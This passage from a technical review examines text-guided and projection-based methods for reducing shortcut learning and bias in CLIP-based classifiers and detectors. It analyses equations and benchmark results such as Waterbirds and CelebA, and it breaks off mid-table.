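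Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested several remedies on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned the robot model π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When asked to do the second task from the first camera's position, the robot often did the first task instead, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials with such new pairings of task and camera. Generating images of each task from the other camera's position raised success to 55%. Adding real demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised it to 75%.

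More variation does not always help. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new pairings fell to zero because the camera position now identified the task. Random text differences carry the same risk if the choice of difference depends on the room. The middle term in the expected loss would no longer be zero, and the model could learn to predict the answer from the added vector.

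## Learning the change of domain, or training on text alone

The navigation agent received the same few text differences for every camera image. Dunlap and colleagues' method, LADS (Latent Augmentation using Domain descriptionS), instead trains a small network to move each image embedding in the direction that a pair of sentences describes. On birds against backgrounds absent from the training images, it raised accuracy from 62% to 72%, although descriptions of two irrelevant places produced more than half of that gain. Other methods retrain a classifier on the sentences themselves. They also improve accuracy on rare combinations, but the best results came from a method that used labelled images to decide when to stop training.

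### How LADS works

The user supplies labelled images from one domain, the class names, and descriptions of the old and new domains, such as "a photo of a puffin" and "a painting of a puffin". LADS keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and trains a separate two-layer network $f$ for each new domain. The network takes an image embedding $z_i$ and returns an altered one, and it learns by minimising two losses.

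The domain-alignment loss compares the direction in which $f$ moves an embedding with the text difference for that image's class $y_i$:

$$
L_{\text{DA}}=\sum_i\Big[1-\cos\big(f(z_i)-z_i,\;\phi_T(t_{\text{new}},y_i)-\phi_T(t_{\text{old}},y_i)\big)\Big].
$$

This loss is zero if every embedding moves exactly along its text difference. It sets no limit on how far the embedding moves, because a cosine ignores length, so an embedding could drift until it no longer resembles a puffin. The class-consistency loss counters this by checking whether zero-shot classification still recognises the altered embedding:

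$$
L_{\text{CC}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{f(z_i)\cdot\phi_T(y_i)}}{\sum_c e^{f(z_i)\cdot\phi_T(c)}} .
$$

The network is trained to minimise $\alpha L_{\text{DA}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{CC}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. LADS then fits a linear probe on the original and altered embeddings together, giving each altered embedding the label of its original. At test time the probe receives ordinary CLIP embeddings, so the network is not needed.

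To correct a dataset bias, LADS must also choose a direction for each image. The embedding of a bird in a forest should move towards water, and vice versa. LADS uses zero-shot CLIP to guess each image's background from the sentences "a photo of a {} in the forest" and "a photo of a {} on the water", then picks the direction accordingly. The user has to suspect that background matters but does not have to label any backgrounds. If CLIP mistakes a forest for water, the text difference has the wrong sign and the embedding moves further towards forest.

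Suppose each embedding has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the second is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for a forest background. If every bird is on its usual background, the training set contains only $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which a probe can separate by either coordinate. Perfect alterations add $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ with their original labels. The only weights that fit all four points exactly are then $(1,0)$, which ignore the background.

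The original embeddings have to stay in the training set. In this example, the direction of the change depends on the background, which depends on the bird, so the label can be inferred from the change. A probe trained only on $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ with a penalty on large weights would learn the weights $(0.5,-0.5)$ and treat water as evidence of a landbird.

### The bird results and the choice of words

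On Dunlap and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, where every training and validation image shows a bird on its usual background, LADS raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 62.31% to 71.80% and left accuracy on usual ones at about 98%. The figure for unusual backgrounds combines both kinds of bird, but landbirds make up 78% of these images in the standard test set, for which *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land. So accuracy on waterbirds on land, usually the hardest group, could be well below 72%.

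The team also trained the network with each loss separately. To see where the altered embeddings ended up, they found the test image nearest each one and checked its background and class. Accuracies are averages over five training runs, reported with standard deviations.

| Loss used to train the network | Accuracy, unusual backgrounds | Nearest image has intended background | Nearest image has same class |
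|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No altered embeddings | 62.3% ± 3.8 | – | – |
| Domain alignment only | 59.3% ± 9.4 | 86.0% | 94.9% |
| Class consistency only | 59.4% ± 7.3 | 50.5% | 96.3% |
| Class consistency, new background named in the text | 65.5% ± 1.3 | 52.0% | 96.2% |
| Both losses | 71.8% ± 0.4 | 90.6% | 95.3% |

Only the combination gave a large and stable gain. Dunlap and colleagues say domain alignment alone did poorly because it discards class information, but the last column hardly supports this for Waterbirds, where the class score was 94.9% with domain alignment alone and 95.3% with both losses. The explanation fits better on a harder task with 200 bird species, where the training images are photographs and the new domain is paintings. There, dropping the class loss reduced the class score from 54.8% to 37.5% and accuracy on paintings from 66.2% to 53.7%.

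The single-loss results are unreliable. In another set of Waterbirds runs, which varied $\alpha$, class consistency alone reached 67.0%, nearly eight points more than in the table. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75 all gave 72% to 73%, so the method is not sensitive to the exact balance between the two losses.

To find out how much the wording matters, the team replaced the two descriptions and left the rest of the method alone.

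| Old and new descriptions | Accuracy, unusual backgrounds |
|---|---:|
| "a photo of a {} on forest" / "… on water" | 71.8% ± 0.4 |
| "there is a picture of a {} on forest" / "… on water" | 72.4% ± 0.6 |
| "a photo of a {} at disco" / "… at Supreme Court" | 67.8% ± 1.0 |
| "{} threaten old seminar" / "{} thank stable student" | 56.2% ± 2.4 |
| No altered embeddings | 62.3% ± 3.8 |

Rephrasing the correct description made no difference. Descriptions naming a disco and the Supreme Court, which have nothing to do with the birds' backgrounds, raised accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 9.5 for forest and water. Naming the correct places therefore accounts for only about four points of the gain. Meaning still matters, since the nonsense pair lowered accuracy by six points compared with the plain probe.

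One plausible explanation is that all changes of place have something in common. The difference between two venues may shift the general character of a scene, such as its light or openness, while the class loss keeps the bird recognisable. Another explanation is that varied embeddings of almost any kind help if they preserve the class. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes only one irrelevant pair and one nonsense pair, and no random direction trained with the same two losses. The plain probe's results also varied by almost four points between runs, so "more than half" is a rough estimate.

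### Digits that changed along with their colour

LADS gained more on Colored MNIST, where colour separates even digits from odd ones in training but not at test. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the training and test conditions.

| Image encoder | Zero-shot, colour named in the text | Plain probe | LADS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 54.4% | 57.0% | 69.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 78.7% | 69.5% | 87.9% |
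| ViT-H/14, trained on LAION | 81.6% | 86.5% | 97.1% |

The altered embeddings were much worse than these results suggest. CLIP recognises handwritten digits badly, so Dunlap and colleagues switched off the class-consistency loss by setting $\alpha=1$. With ViT-L/14, the test image nearest to an altered embedding showed the intended colour in 73% of cases and the right digit in only 55%. For unaltered embeddings, the nearest image showed the right digit in 96% of cases. The altered embedding of a red 4 might therefore be closer to a blue 9 but still be labelled 4.

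Training on such examples adds wrong labels as well as new colours. The wrong labels probably did limited harm because the probe could still learn what each digit looks like from the unaltered embeddings, while the altered ones weakened the link between colour and whether a digit is even or odd. The 18-point gain is therefore poor evidence that moving an embedding along "blue number" minus "red number" approximates recolouring a digit.

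LADS did badly when the new domain was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After training on handwritten digits, the plain probe classified 49.6% of house numbers correctly and LADS 52.0%. Zero-shot CLIP, using prompts that named the kind of picture, reached 57.3% without any training. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish the two kinds of picture, since it identified the kind correctly only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds were equally common, that would be much worse than guessing, so the direction LADS took from the text may even have been wrong.

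"Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains" advises against using LADS if CLIP is very poor at recognising the domains or the classes. It also suggests checking whether a probe beats zero-shot CLIP on the images at hand, which requires no images from the new domain. On OfficeHome, with clip art for training, zero-shot CLIP was better for 37 of the 65 classes. Over all 65 classes, zero-shot CLIP reached 91.3% in the new domains and LADS reached 88.0%. On the other 28 classes, LADS reached 92.3% and zero-shot CLIP 91.4%.

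### Finding failures with sentences

DrML, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses sentences to predict where a classifier will fail. The user lists attributes, such as 200 bird species and four places, and combines them into 800 descriptions, each written in 80 ways. DrML runs the classifier on the embeddings of these sentences and ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier does.

For the coloured-shape test, the team generated 10,000 images of triangles and squares in six colours, three sizes and four positions, but trained the classifier only on orange triangles and green squares. It recognised about 6% of green triangles. DrML ranked green triangles and orange squares among the combinations the classifier handled worst, without using any pictures of them.

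Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each attribute influences a prediction. Let $A$ be the set of attributes and $p_c(F)$ the average predicted probability of class $c$ for sentences that mention the attributes in $F$. The influence of attribute $a$ is its Shapley value, a weighted average of the change in probability when $a$ joins each possible set of other attributes:

$$
s_c(a)=\sum_{F\subseteq A\setminus\{a\}}\frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\big[p_c(F\cup\{a\})-p_c(F)\big].
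$$

| Place in the sentence | Influence on "waterbird" | Colour in the sentence | Influence on "triangle" |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Ocean | +0.31 | Orange | +0.37 |
| Natural lake | +0.07 | Red | −0.05 |
| Broadleaf forest | −0.15 | Pink | −0.12 |
| Bamboo forest | −0.19 | Green | −0.33 |

Neither place nor colour should affect these predictions, so the large scores reveal shortcuts. The smaller scores are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues present the score for pink as a bias towards "square", but the classifier hardly ever misclassified pink triangles in images. This false alarm concerns a colour absent from the training data, the case where a test without images would be most useful.

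Sentences predicted accuracy on real images better than test pictures generated with Stable Diffusion. For the shapes, the correlation was 0.79 for text and 0.53 for generated pictures. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced the wrong subject, in one case generating the square in Moscow for "red square". Text is less suitable for attributes such as texture or orientation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge are hard to describe.

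### Retraining on sentences

DrML repairs a classifier by continuing its training on sentences about the combinations where it fails. For Waterbirds, these follow templates such as "a photo of a {species} in the {place}", with waterbirds in forests and landbirds on water. The table compares this repair with three alternatives. One trains a new classifier on sentences alone. JTT trains on the images twice, giving more weight the second time to those the first classifier got wrong. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a background label for every training image.

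| Test group | Original | Repaired with sentences | Sentences only | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbird on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 73.7% |
| Landbird on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 90.2% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Landbird on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

The repair raised accuracy on both rare groups and barely lowered it on the common ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it outperforms JTT, but it does so on three groups and not on waterbirds on land, the worst group. Group DRO was 18 points ahead of the repair on that group. A classifier trained on text alone did as well there as the repaired classifier, which was trained on images.

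In a second case, retraining on sentences had little effect. The classifier identified gender from photographs of faces, and only 0.3% of its training images showed Black people. Retraining raised accuracy for this group from 90.0% to 90.8%. The original accuracy gap was small, so there was less room for improvement.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their method, unlike JTT and group DRO, can fix errors on kinds of images absent from the training set. The coloured shapes would be the natural test, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports correcting errors on them. The bird experiment does not test the claim, because its training set includes a few waterbirds on land. It is also uncertain whether the method would work on the shapes, because sentences about pink triangles would correct an error that the classifier does not make on images.

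The repair is also restricted to classifiers built on CLIP embeddings. Park, Jeong and Moon (2023) extended it to ordinary image classifiers in *TLDR*. They fit a linear map $W$ and offset $b$ that turn an image's CLIP embedding $u$ into the classifier's features for that image. They also require the map to remove the modality gap $g$, so that $W^\top g=0$ and a caption maps to the same features as its image would. They then retrain the classifier's last layer on mapped text embeddings. They generate synonyms for the classes and backgrounds with a language model and discard any word that CLIP or the classifier assigns to the wrong class. They report results competitive with retraining the last layer on a balanced set of real images.

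A classifier trained on text can also learn a shortcut. A sentence about a waterbird usually contains the word "waterbird", so the classifier can match the word and learn nothing useful about pictures. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed this problem in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, where the error on sentences fell during training while the error on images rose.

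To fix this, they trained the classifier to identify the background as well as the bird. They had GPT-4o write 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenes and water scenes, then joined bird and scene descriptions at random into 10,000 balanced captions. Training adjusts a few artificial word vectors at the start of four class descriptions, one for each combination of bird and background, so that each caption matches its own combination best. For an image, the method finds the best-matching combination and reports only the bird, so the prediction need not depend on the background even though the model has to recognise it.

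| Method (ViT-L/14) | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| Trained on text, bird or hair colour only | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| Trained on text, with background or gender as well | 87.8% | 85.3% |

The 87.8% result is far above the worst-group accuracy of the DrML repair, though the studies used different encoders. It also beat the 86.5% that Yang and colleagues obtained by training the same word vectors on 53 real images per group. Despite its name, the method still relies on images, because the team chose when to stop training and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. Using images for this matters a great deal because the method's error on images can rise while its training error falls.

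A stricter experiment on CelebA hair colour avoided group labels. The team treated the spurious attribute, gender, as unknown, balanced the sentences for another attribute, such as age or nose size, and chose the settings by average accuracy. With a ResNet-50 encoder, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.9% to between 80.7% and 85.0%, depending on the attribute. Text training therefore helps without group labels, even when the sentences are balanced for an attribute that doesn't cause the bias. Part of the benefit must come from something other than breaking the link between hair colour and gender.

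### Detecting objects in bad weather

Object detectors must locate each object in an image as well as name it. Like the better navigation agent, they therefore use a grid of features instead of CLIP's final embedding. A text difference can't be added directly to such features, but Vidit, Engilberge and Salzmann found a way around this in *CLIP the Gap* for a detector trained on daytime driving scenes.

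They wrote 15 descriptions that combine snow, fog, cloud, rain or storm with day, evening or night. For a crop of a training image with embedding $z$, the target for description $j$ is

$$
z_j^*=z+\frac{q_j-q_s}{\lVert q_j-q_s\rVert},
$$

where $q_j$ is the text embedding of the description and $q_s$ that of "an image taken during the day". They then searched for a change $A_j$ to the grid features that, after passing through the rest of the image encoder, brings the final embedding close to $z_j^*$. A penalty keeps the embedding near its starting point. The search used random crops from many images, so each description yields one change that applies to all of them. When training the detector, they averaged a randomly chosen $A_j$ over the grid and added it to every position, with a probability of one half. The detector runs without these changes at test time.

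The study includes the controls that the navigation experiment lacked. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the detector finds and labels objects, and a perfect score is 100. The detector was trained only on clear daytime scenes. The last column averages the four test conditions.

| Version of the detector | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog by day | Average |
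|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard, starting from ImageNet weights | 34.4 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 32.0 | 26.2 |
| Standard, starting from CLIP weights | 37.0 | 31.0 | 15.7 | 37.5 | 30.3 |
| Full design, no feature changes | 35.9 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| Full design, random changes | 36.0 | 30.4 | 15.3 | 37.3 | 29.8 |
| Full design, changes from unrelated places | 36.4 | 30.2 | 15.9 | 37.9 | 30.1 |
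| Full design, changes from weather descriptions | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 | 31.6 |

Most of the improvement over the standard detector came from starting with CLIP's weights, which added about four points on average. The weather descriptions added another 1.2 points. That gain seems to depend on the meaning of the descriptions, because random changes and descriptions of deserts, oceans, forests and mountains both left the average slightly below the version with no changes. Vidit and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so a one-point difference in a single condition could be chance. The benefit was largest for rain at night, the condition furthest from the training images.

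Irrelevant places gave no benefit here, but in LADS they gave more than half of the benefit. One likely reason is that the forest-to-water bias in LADS is about places, so a disco or a courthouse is more relevant to it than a desert is to rain. The methods also differ in other ways, and LADS has a class-consistency loss that may help regardless of the text.

### Using many descriptions

LADS requires the user to name the new domain, which is impossible if nobody knows where the model will run. The usual alternative is to cover a wide range of possible domains. In *Domain Generalization in CLIP via Learning with Diverse Text Prompts*, Wen, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this by writing descriptions of the classes in varied contexts. While training on images, they use the descriptions to identify and suppress features that change with context, to check that the remaining features stay stable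 across contexts, and to add variety where the training images are too alike. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on five datasets from DomainBed, a standard benchmark for unseen domains. Those datasets mostly test changes of style and source, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can handle a spurious attribute correlated with the label.

Varied descriptions can also replace training. *CLIPCEIL* used labelled images from several domains to select embedding channels that vary little between domains. *Zero Shot Domain Generalisation via Prompt Driven Feature Refinement* (2026) makes a similar selection from text. A language model lists possible domains, such as "sketch" or "on grass", and the method scores each channel on the embeddings of every class described in every domain. This relies on the assumption that a channel that is stable across sentences is also stable across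 images, which is a version of the shared-direction assumption applied to single coordinates.

*Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) learns the styles as artificial words, with one loss that makes the styles differ and another that keeps each style consistent across classes. Since nobody wrote these words, their meaning is not obvious, so the study uses Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from them. The pictures vary visibly in style.

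### Editing features without text

A classifier's own mistakes can indicate how to alter features, with no description at all. In HSFM, Yazdan Parast and colleagues keep the image encoder frozen and treat the embeddings of a small set of training images, $H$, as adjustable numbers. They first collect a hard set $Q$ of the validation images in each class on which the classifier has the highest loss. They then alternate between two steps. The inner step trains the linear classifier briefly on $H$, which gives weights $W'(H)$. The outer step changes $H$ so that the resulting classifier does better on the hard set:

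$$
H\leftarrow H-\eta\,\nabla_H\,\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,y)\in Q}\ell\big(W'(H)\,q,\;y\big),
$$

where $q$ is the embedding of a hard image, $y$ its label, $\ell$ the classification loss and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient passes through the inner training, so it shows how each embedding should move to produce a better classifier. The procedure takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

With a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.1%. On frozen CLIP embeddings, it rose from 68.4% to 80.5%, and average accuracy rose from 89.4% to 94.1%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also generated images from edited CLIP embeddings, using a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts them as input. In their examples, the edits moved waterbirds from water to land and landbirds from land to water. The optimisation had found the same kind of change that LADS takes from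 a sentence, without any input identifying background as the problem.

These scores do not show that text is unnecessary, because HSFM used information that was unavailable to LADS. Its validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, which are the images likely to enter the hard set. The team also used group labels on the validation images to choose the final model. In Dunlap and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, the hard set would contain only birds on their usual backgrounds. The HSFM team did not test editing the same embeddings with text differences, which would show whether text still helps when images of birds on unusual backgrounds are available.

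A modest number of exceptions may be enough to reduce dataset bias. MetaShift tests models on cats and dogs in surroundings that the training images lack, and its validation set has only 81 images, all from the new surroundings. HSFM still raised worst-group accuracy from 64.1% to 77.2%. Retraining the last layer directly on validation images reached 72.8%, and a method that generates new training images reached 81.2%.

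## Removing an attribute's directions from embeddings

The methods described so far train a classifier to ignore an attribute. A projection instead removes the attribute's directions from the embeddings, so it can improve zero-shot classification without training. On Waterbirds, three quite different methods of removing background information each raised CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. None guarantees that the information is gone. The best-known method changes only the text embeddings, and an attribute can remain recoverable even when a linear probe cannot detect it.

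### Projecting attribute prompts out of class descriptions

Chuang and colleagues found that the sentences used in zero-shot classification are biased towards each bird's usual background. Their description of a landbird had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a description of land and 0.66 with one of water. For a waterbird, the figures were 0.65 and 0.70. The embeddings of these sentences are the classifier's weights, so an image's background affects its score for each bird.

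The remedy is to subtract the part of each class embedding that lies along the attribute. For a class embedding $z$ and a single attribute embedding $a$, this leaves

$$
z-\frac{a\cdot z}{a\cdot a}\,a ,
$$

which is perpendicular to $a$. With several attribute prompts, let their embeddings be the columns of a matrix $A$. The combination $Ac$ closest to $z$ satisfies $A^\top(z-Ac)=0$, so $c=(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top z$. Subtracting $Ac$ from $z$ gives $P_0z$, where

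$$
P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .
$$

An orthogonal projection removes the attribute's directions from the embeddings. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues used eight prompts, four about land (such as "This is a picture of a forest") and four about water.

The projection removes everything a prompt's embedding encodes along its direction, including content unrelated to the attribute. The land prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the landbird description, so projecting out its direction removes 56% of that description's squared length. Most of this cannot be specific to land, because the land prompt is almost as similar to the waterbird description. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* and remove only differences between prompts, such as "male doctor" minus "female doctor".

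The lost information matters less for classification, because anything that two class descriptions share largely cancels when the classifier compares them. Image generation depends on the prompt's full content. When Lian and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 32.8 to 19.7 with the orthogonal projection applied to the prompts, and to 24.2 with their own method.

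### The calibrated projection

Chuang and colleagues also use differences, but as a correction to $P_0$. They write pairs of sentences that describe the same class with different attributes, such as "This is a picture of a landbird with land background" and the same sentence with "water". A good projection should make the two embeddings in each pair nearly equal. With $d_1,\dots,d_n$ as the differences between the two embeddings in each of $n$ pairs, the team chooses the matrix $P$ that minimises

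$$
\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert Pd_k\rVert^2 .
$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the orthogonal projection, and the second penalises any difference that survives within a pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$
P\,(I+\lambda M)=P_0,\qquad M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_kd_k^\top ,
$$

so the solution is

$$
P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda M)^{-1}.
$$

The inverse matrix shrinks a direction more when the pairs differ more along it. Suppose there is one pair, whose difference $d$ has length 0.5, and $\lambda=100$. Multiplying $d$ by $I+100\,dd^\top$ stretches it by a factor of $1+100\times0.25=26$, so the inverse shrinks it to 1/26 of its length. Directions perpendicular to $d$ do not change. The orthogonal projection then removes whatever lies along the attribute prompts.

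The number of pairs also matters, because the penalty weight is divided among them. If ten pairs all had the same difference, it would still shrink to 1/26. If their differences were all perpendicular, each would have a weight of only 10 and would shrink to 1/3.5. The calibration is therefore strongest along directions that many pairs share.

Chuang and colleagues prove that the inverse matrix also solves the problem of finding a vector close to a class embedding while penalizing the squared difference between the vector's dot products with the embeddings of the two sentences in each pair. Adding random text differences imposes the same kind of penalty on a linear predictor. Here the penalty applies to weights that came from a sentence, so it needs no training images.

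| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Orthogonal projection | 61.4% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |

Calibration improved worst-group accuracy on both datasets, while the plain projection slightly lowered it on CelebA. The plain projection's 61.4% on Waterbirds is uncertain because Chuang and colleagues report the same worst-group accuracy, average and gap for a ResNet-50 on CelebA. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the paper does not show which entry is correct. The calibrated results do not have this problem. With the ResNet-50, calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.9% to 82.2% on CelebA.

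Methods that use labelled images still have an advantage on Waterbirds. Among the results Chuang and colleagues list for comparison, a small network trained on CLIP embeddings with a contrastive loss reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group with ViT-L/14.

The wording of the pairs mattered far more than the penalty weight $\lambda$. Values of $\lambda$ from 200 to 1,000 all gave between 71.8% and 74.0% on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50. Leaving the class names out of the pairs lowered the result from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA, well below ordinary zero-shot classification. If CLIP's text embeddings were exactly additive, the class name would cancel within each pair and leaving it out would make no difference.

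A test on image generation is more favourable to additivity. Chuang and colleagues computed a matrix from male and female versions of prompts about 80 professions, then applied it to 20 others. For the new professions, the average distance between the two versions fell from 0.54 to 0.16, so roughly nine-tenths of the squared difference lay in directions learned from the first 80. The effect on the pictures was smaller. For the new professions, a measure of gender imbalance, which is zero if men and women appear equally often, fell from 0.41 to 0.35.

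### Changing text, images or both

The calibrated projection does not change the image embeddings. A linear probe trained on them could still learn to associate green with bedrooms, and a classifier trained to detect wall colour would work as well as before. The method is meant only to keep predictions the same when the attribute changes, for classifiers whose weights come from the corrected sentences.

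For zero-shot classification with an orthogonal projection, correcting the images as well would change nothing. The matrix $P_0$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so for an image embedding $u$ and a class embedding $v$

$$
(P_0v)\cdot u=(P_0v)\cdot(P_0u).
$$

Rescaling the projected image embedding to length one multiplies its scores for all classes by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. Whether the projection is applied to the image or the text embeddings does matter when training a new classifier on the image embeddings. It also matters in image search, which ranks different images against one sentence, because the lengths of the image embeddings can affect the ranking.

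Lian and colleagues argue that a correction must treat both sides, and they tested this with their own method. On CelebA, they measured how much the accuracy of hair colour classification differed between groups defined by gender and age. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, they measured how much the gender balance of search results differed from that of the collection.

| Embeddings corrected | CelebA: largest gap between groups | Flickr30K: gender skew in search |
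|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45.0 | 20.3 |
| Images only | 41.7 | 13.4 |
| Text only | 41.1 | 13.3 |
| Both | 40.1 | 11.8 |

Correcting both the image and text embeddings worked best, but correcting text alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement on each dataset. Correcting the images as well may help because the method does not remove the attribute completely. It balances the attribute information that remains against the departure from the original embedding, so that each is the same fraction of its maximum. If the attribute component is small, the method keeps about 38% of it. Correcting one side then leaves about 38% of the attribute's contribution to the image-text similarity, and correcting both along the same directions leaves about 15%. Projecting the attribute out completely on either side would reduce that contribution to zero.

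Partial removal kept the embeddings useful. On CelebA, the F1 score for hair colour rose from 54.0 to 56.5, whereas Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection lowered it to 50.1. The calibrated projection also reduced the largest gap only from 45.0 to 42.4 and slightly increased the average gap. Its results looked much better in its original CelebA test, but that test considered only gender and used worst-group accuracy.

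### Finding the directions in images

A text prompt may miss part of how an attribute affects an image embedding. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, find the attribute's directions from labelled images instead. Their method, SPD (Subspace Projection Debiasing), fits a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, removes the directions of its weights from the embeddings, and repeats this on what remains. It then adds a vector to every embedding to bring the average back to a neutral position. This vector can't reveal the attribute because it is the same for all images.

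One experiment tested how much linear probes could still recover from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. SFID, an earlier method included for comparison, overwrites the 100 coordinates that best predict the attribute.

| Treatment of the attribute | Gender (chance 50%) | Race (chance 14%) | Age (chance 11%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
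| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 100 coordinates overwritten (SFID) | 94.0% | 70.9% | 59.6% |
| 1 direction removed | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 directions removed | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 directions removed | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |

Overwriting almost a fifth of the coordinates had hardly any effect, which fits the small gain from dropping single channels in *CLIPCEIL*. Removing ten directions hid much more, but gender, race and age all remained detectable above chance. It also damaged other information. For example, removing ten directions for age cut the accuracy of a gender probe to 55.5%, lower than after removing ten directions for gender.

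Removing an attribute's directions reduced a probe's ability to detect the attribute much more than it changed CLIP's predictions. Zhao and colleagues removed five directions and tested zero-shot recognition of 52 occupations. The average difference between groups in how often CLIP predicted an occupation fell from 11.6 to 9.9 points, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. This measure does not compare people who have the same occupation, so even a perfect classifier would show a difference if the photographs contained more female nurses than male ones. The results therefore cannot be compared with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which the study does not report.

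Labelled photographs of different people differ in many ways besides gender. Pairs that differ only in the attribute avoid this problem. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, developed CLIP-ICM, a method for such data. They assume that hidden factors generate each image, and that some stay the same across environments while others vary. They prove that, under their assumptions, a linear map can recover the stable factors from CLIP's embedding, given data in which only the varying factors change. CLIP-ICM estimates this map, applies it to both image and text embeddings, and classifies images in the remaining space.

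Given pairs of images meant to differ only in the attribute, deleting the directions in which the paired embeddings differ most prevents most of the change in a linear classifier's score when the attribute changes. Like the redness direction in the melanoma experiment, these directions come from images rather than text, but they depend on the quality of the pairs. If an editing program blurs the furniture when it repaints a wall, deleting these directions will also delete some information about sharpness.

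Song and colleagues motivate CLIP-ICM with Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras at four fixed locations. A linear probe on frozen CLIP embeddings averaged 83.0% accuracy when they trained it at the location used for testing, but 60.2% when they trained it at the other three. Fine-tuning the image encoder raised accuracy at a new location from 33.9% to 63.6% on the kinds of animal in the training set, but lowered it from 34.5% to 24.6% on other kinds. Song and colleagues report that CLIP-ICM improves CLIP's accuracy on DomainBed and several variants of ImageNet, though these benchmarks are weak tests of how a method handles a spurious attribute.

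### Removing components that people can name

Another approach breaks CLIP's image embeddings, or the encoder that produces them, into components and uses text only to decide which ones to remove. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from SPD's) describes each image embedding as a weighted sum of 50 learned vectors, or concepts. The method finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then rotates them so that each image has large weights on only a few concepts, which makes the concepts easier to interpret.

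To find background concepts in Waterbirds, the team compared each concept with sentences that paired various birds with various backgrounds. They treated a concept as background if its best-matching sentences shared a setting but named different birds. They then set the weights of these concepts to zero, rebuilt the image embeddings from the remaining concepts, and ran ordinary zero-shot classification on the rebuilt embeddings.

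Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edited the encoder itself and needed no images to do it. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), examines attention heads, the parts of the encoder that move information between regions of an image. One matrix in each head determines what information it passes on. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

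$$
W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,a_i b_i^\top ,
$$

which means that the head detects a pattern $a_i$ and adds $b_i$ to its output with strength $\sigma_i$. SITH describes each output vector $b_i$ as a combination of a few words or phrases. The description of one vector includes "scarlet reds" and "red background", and that of another "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

The last four layers of the ViT-L/14 encoder the team studied contain 4,096 such vectors. They used a language model to pick out the descriptions that concerned backgrounds, then set the corresponding strengths to zero. They also tried removing the same number of vectors at random, and removing whole heads that an earlier method, TextSpan, had associated with backgrounds.

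| Encoder and change | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average |
|---|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32, unchanged | 38.1% | 84.8% |
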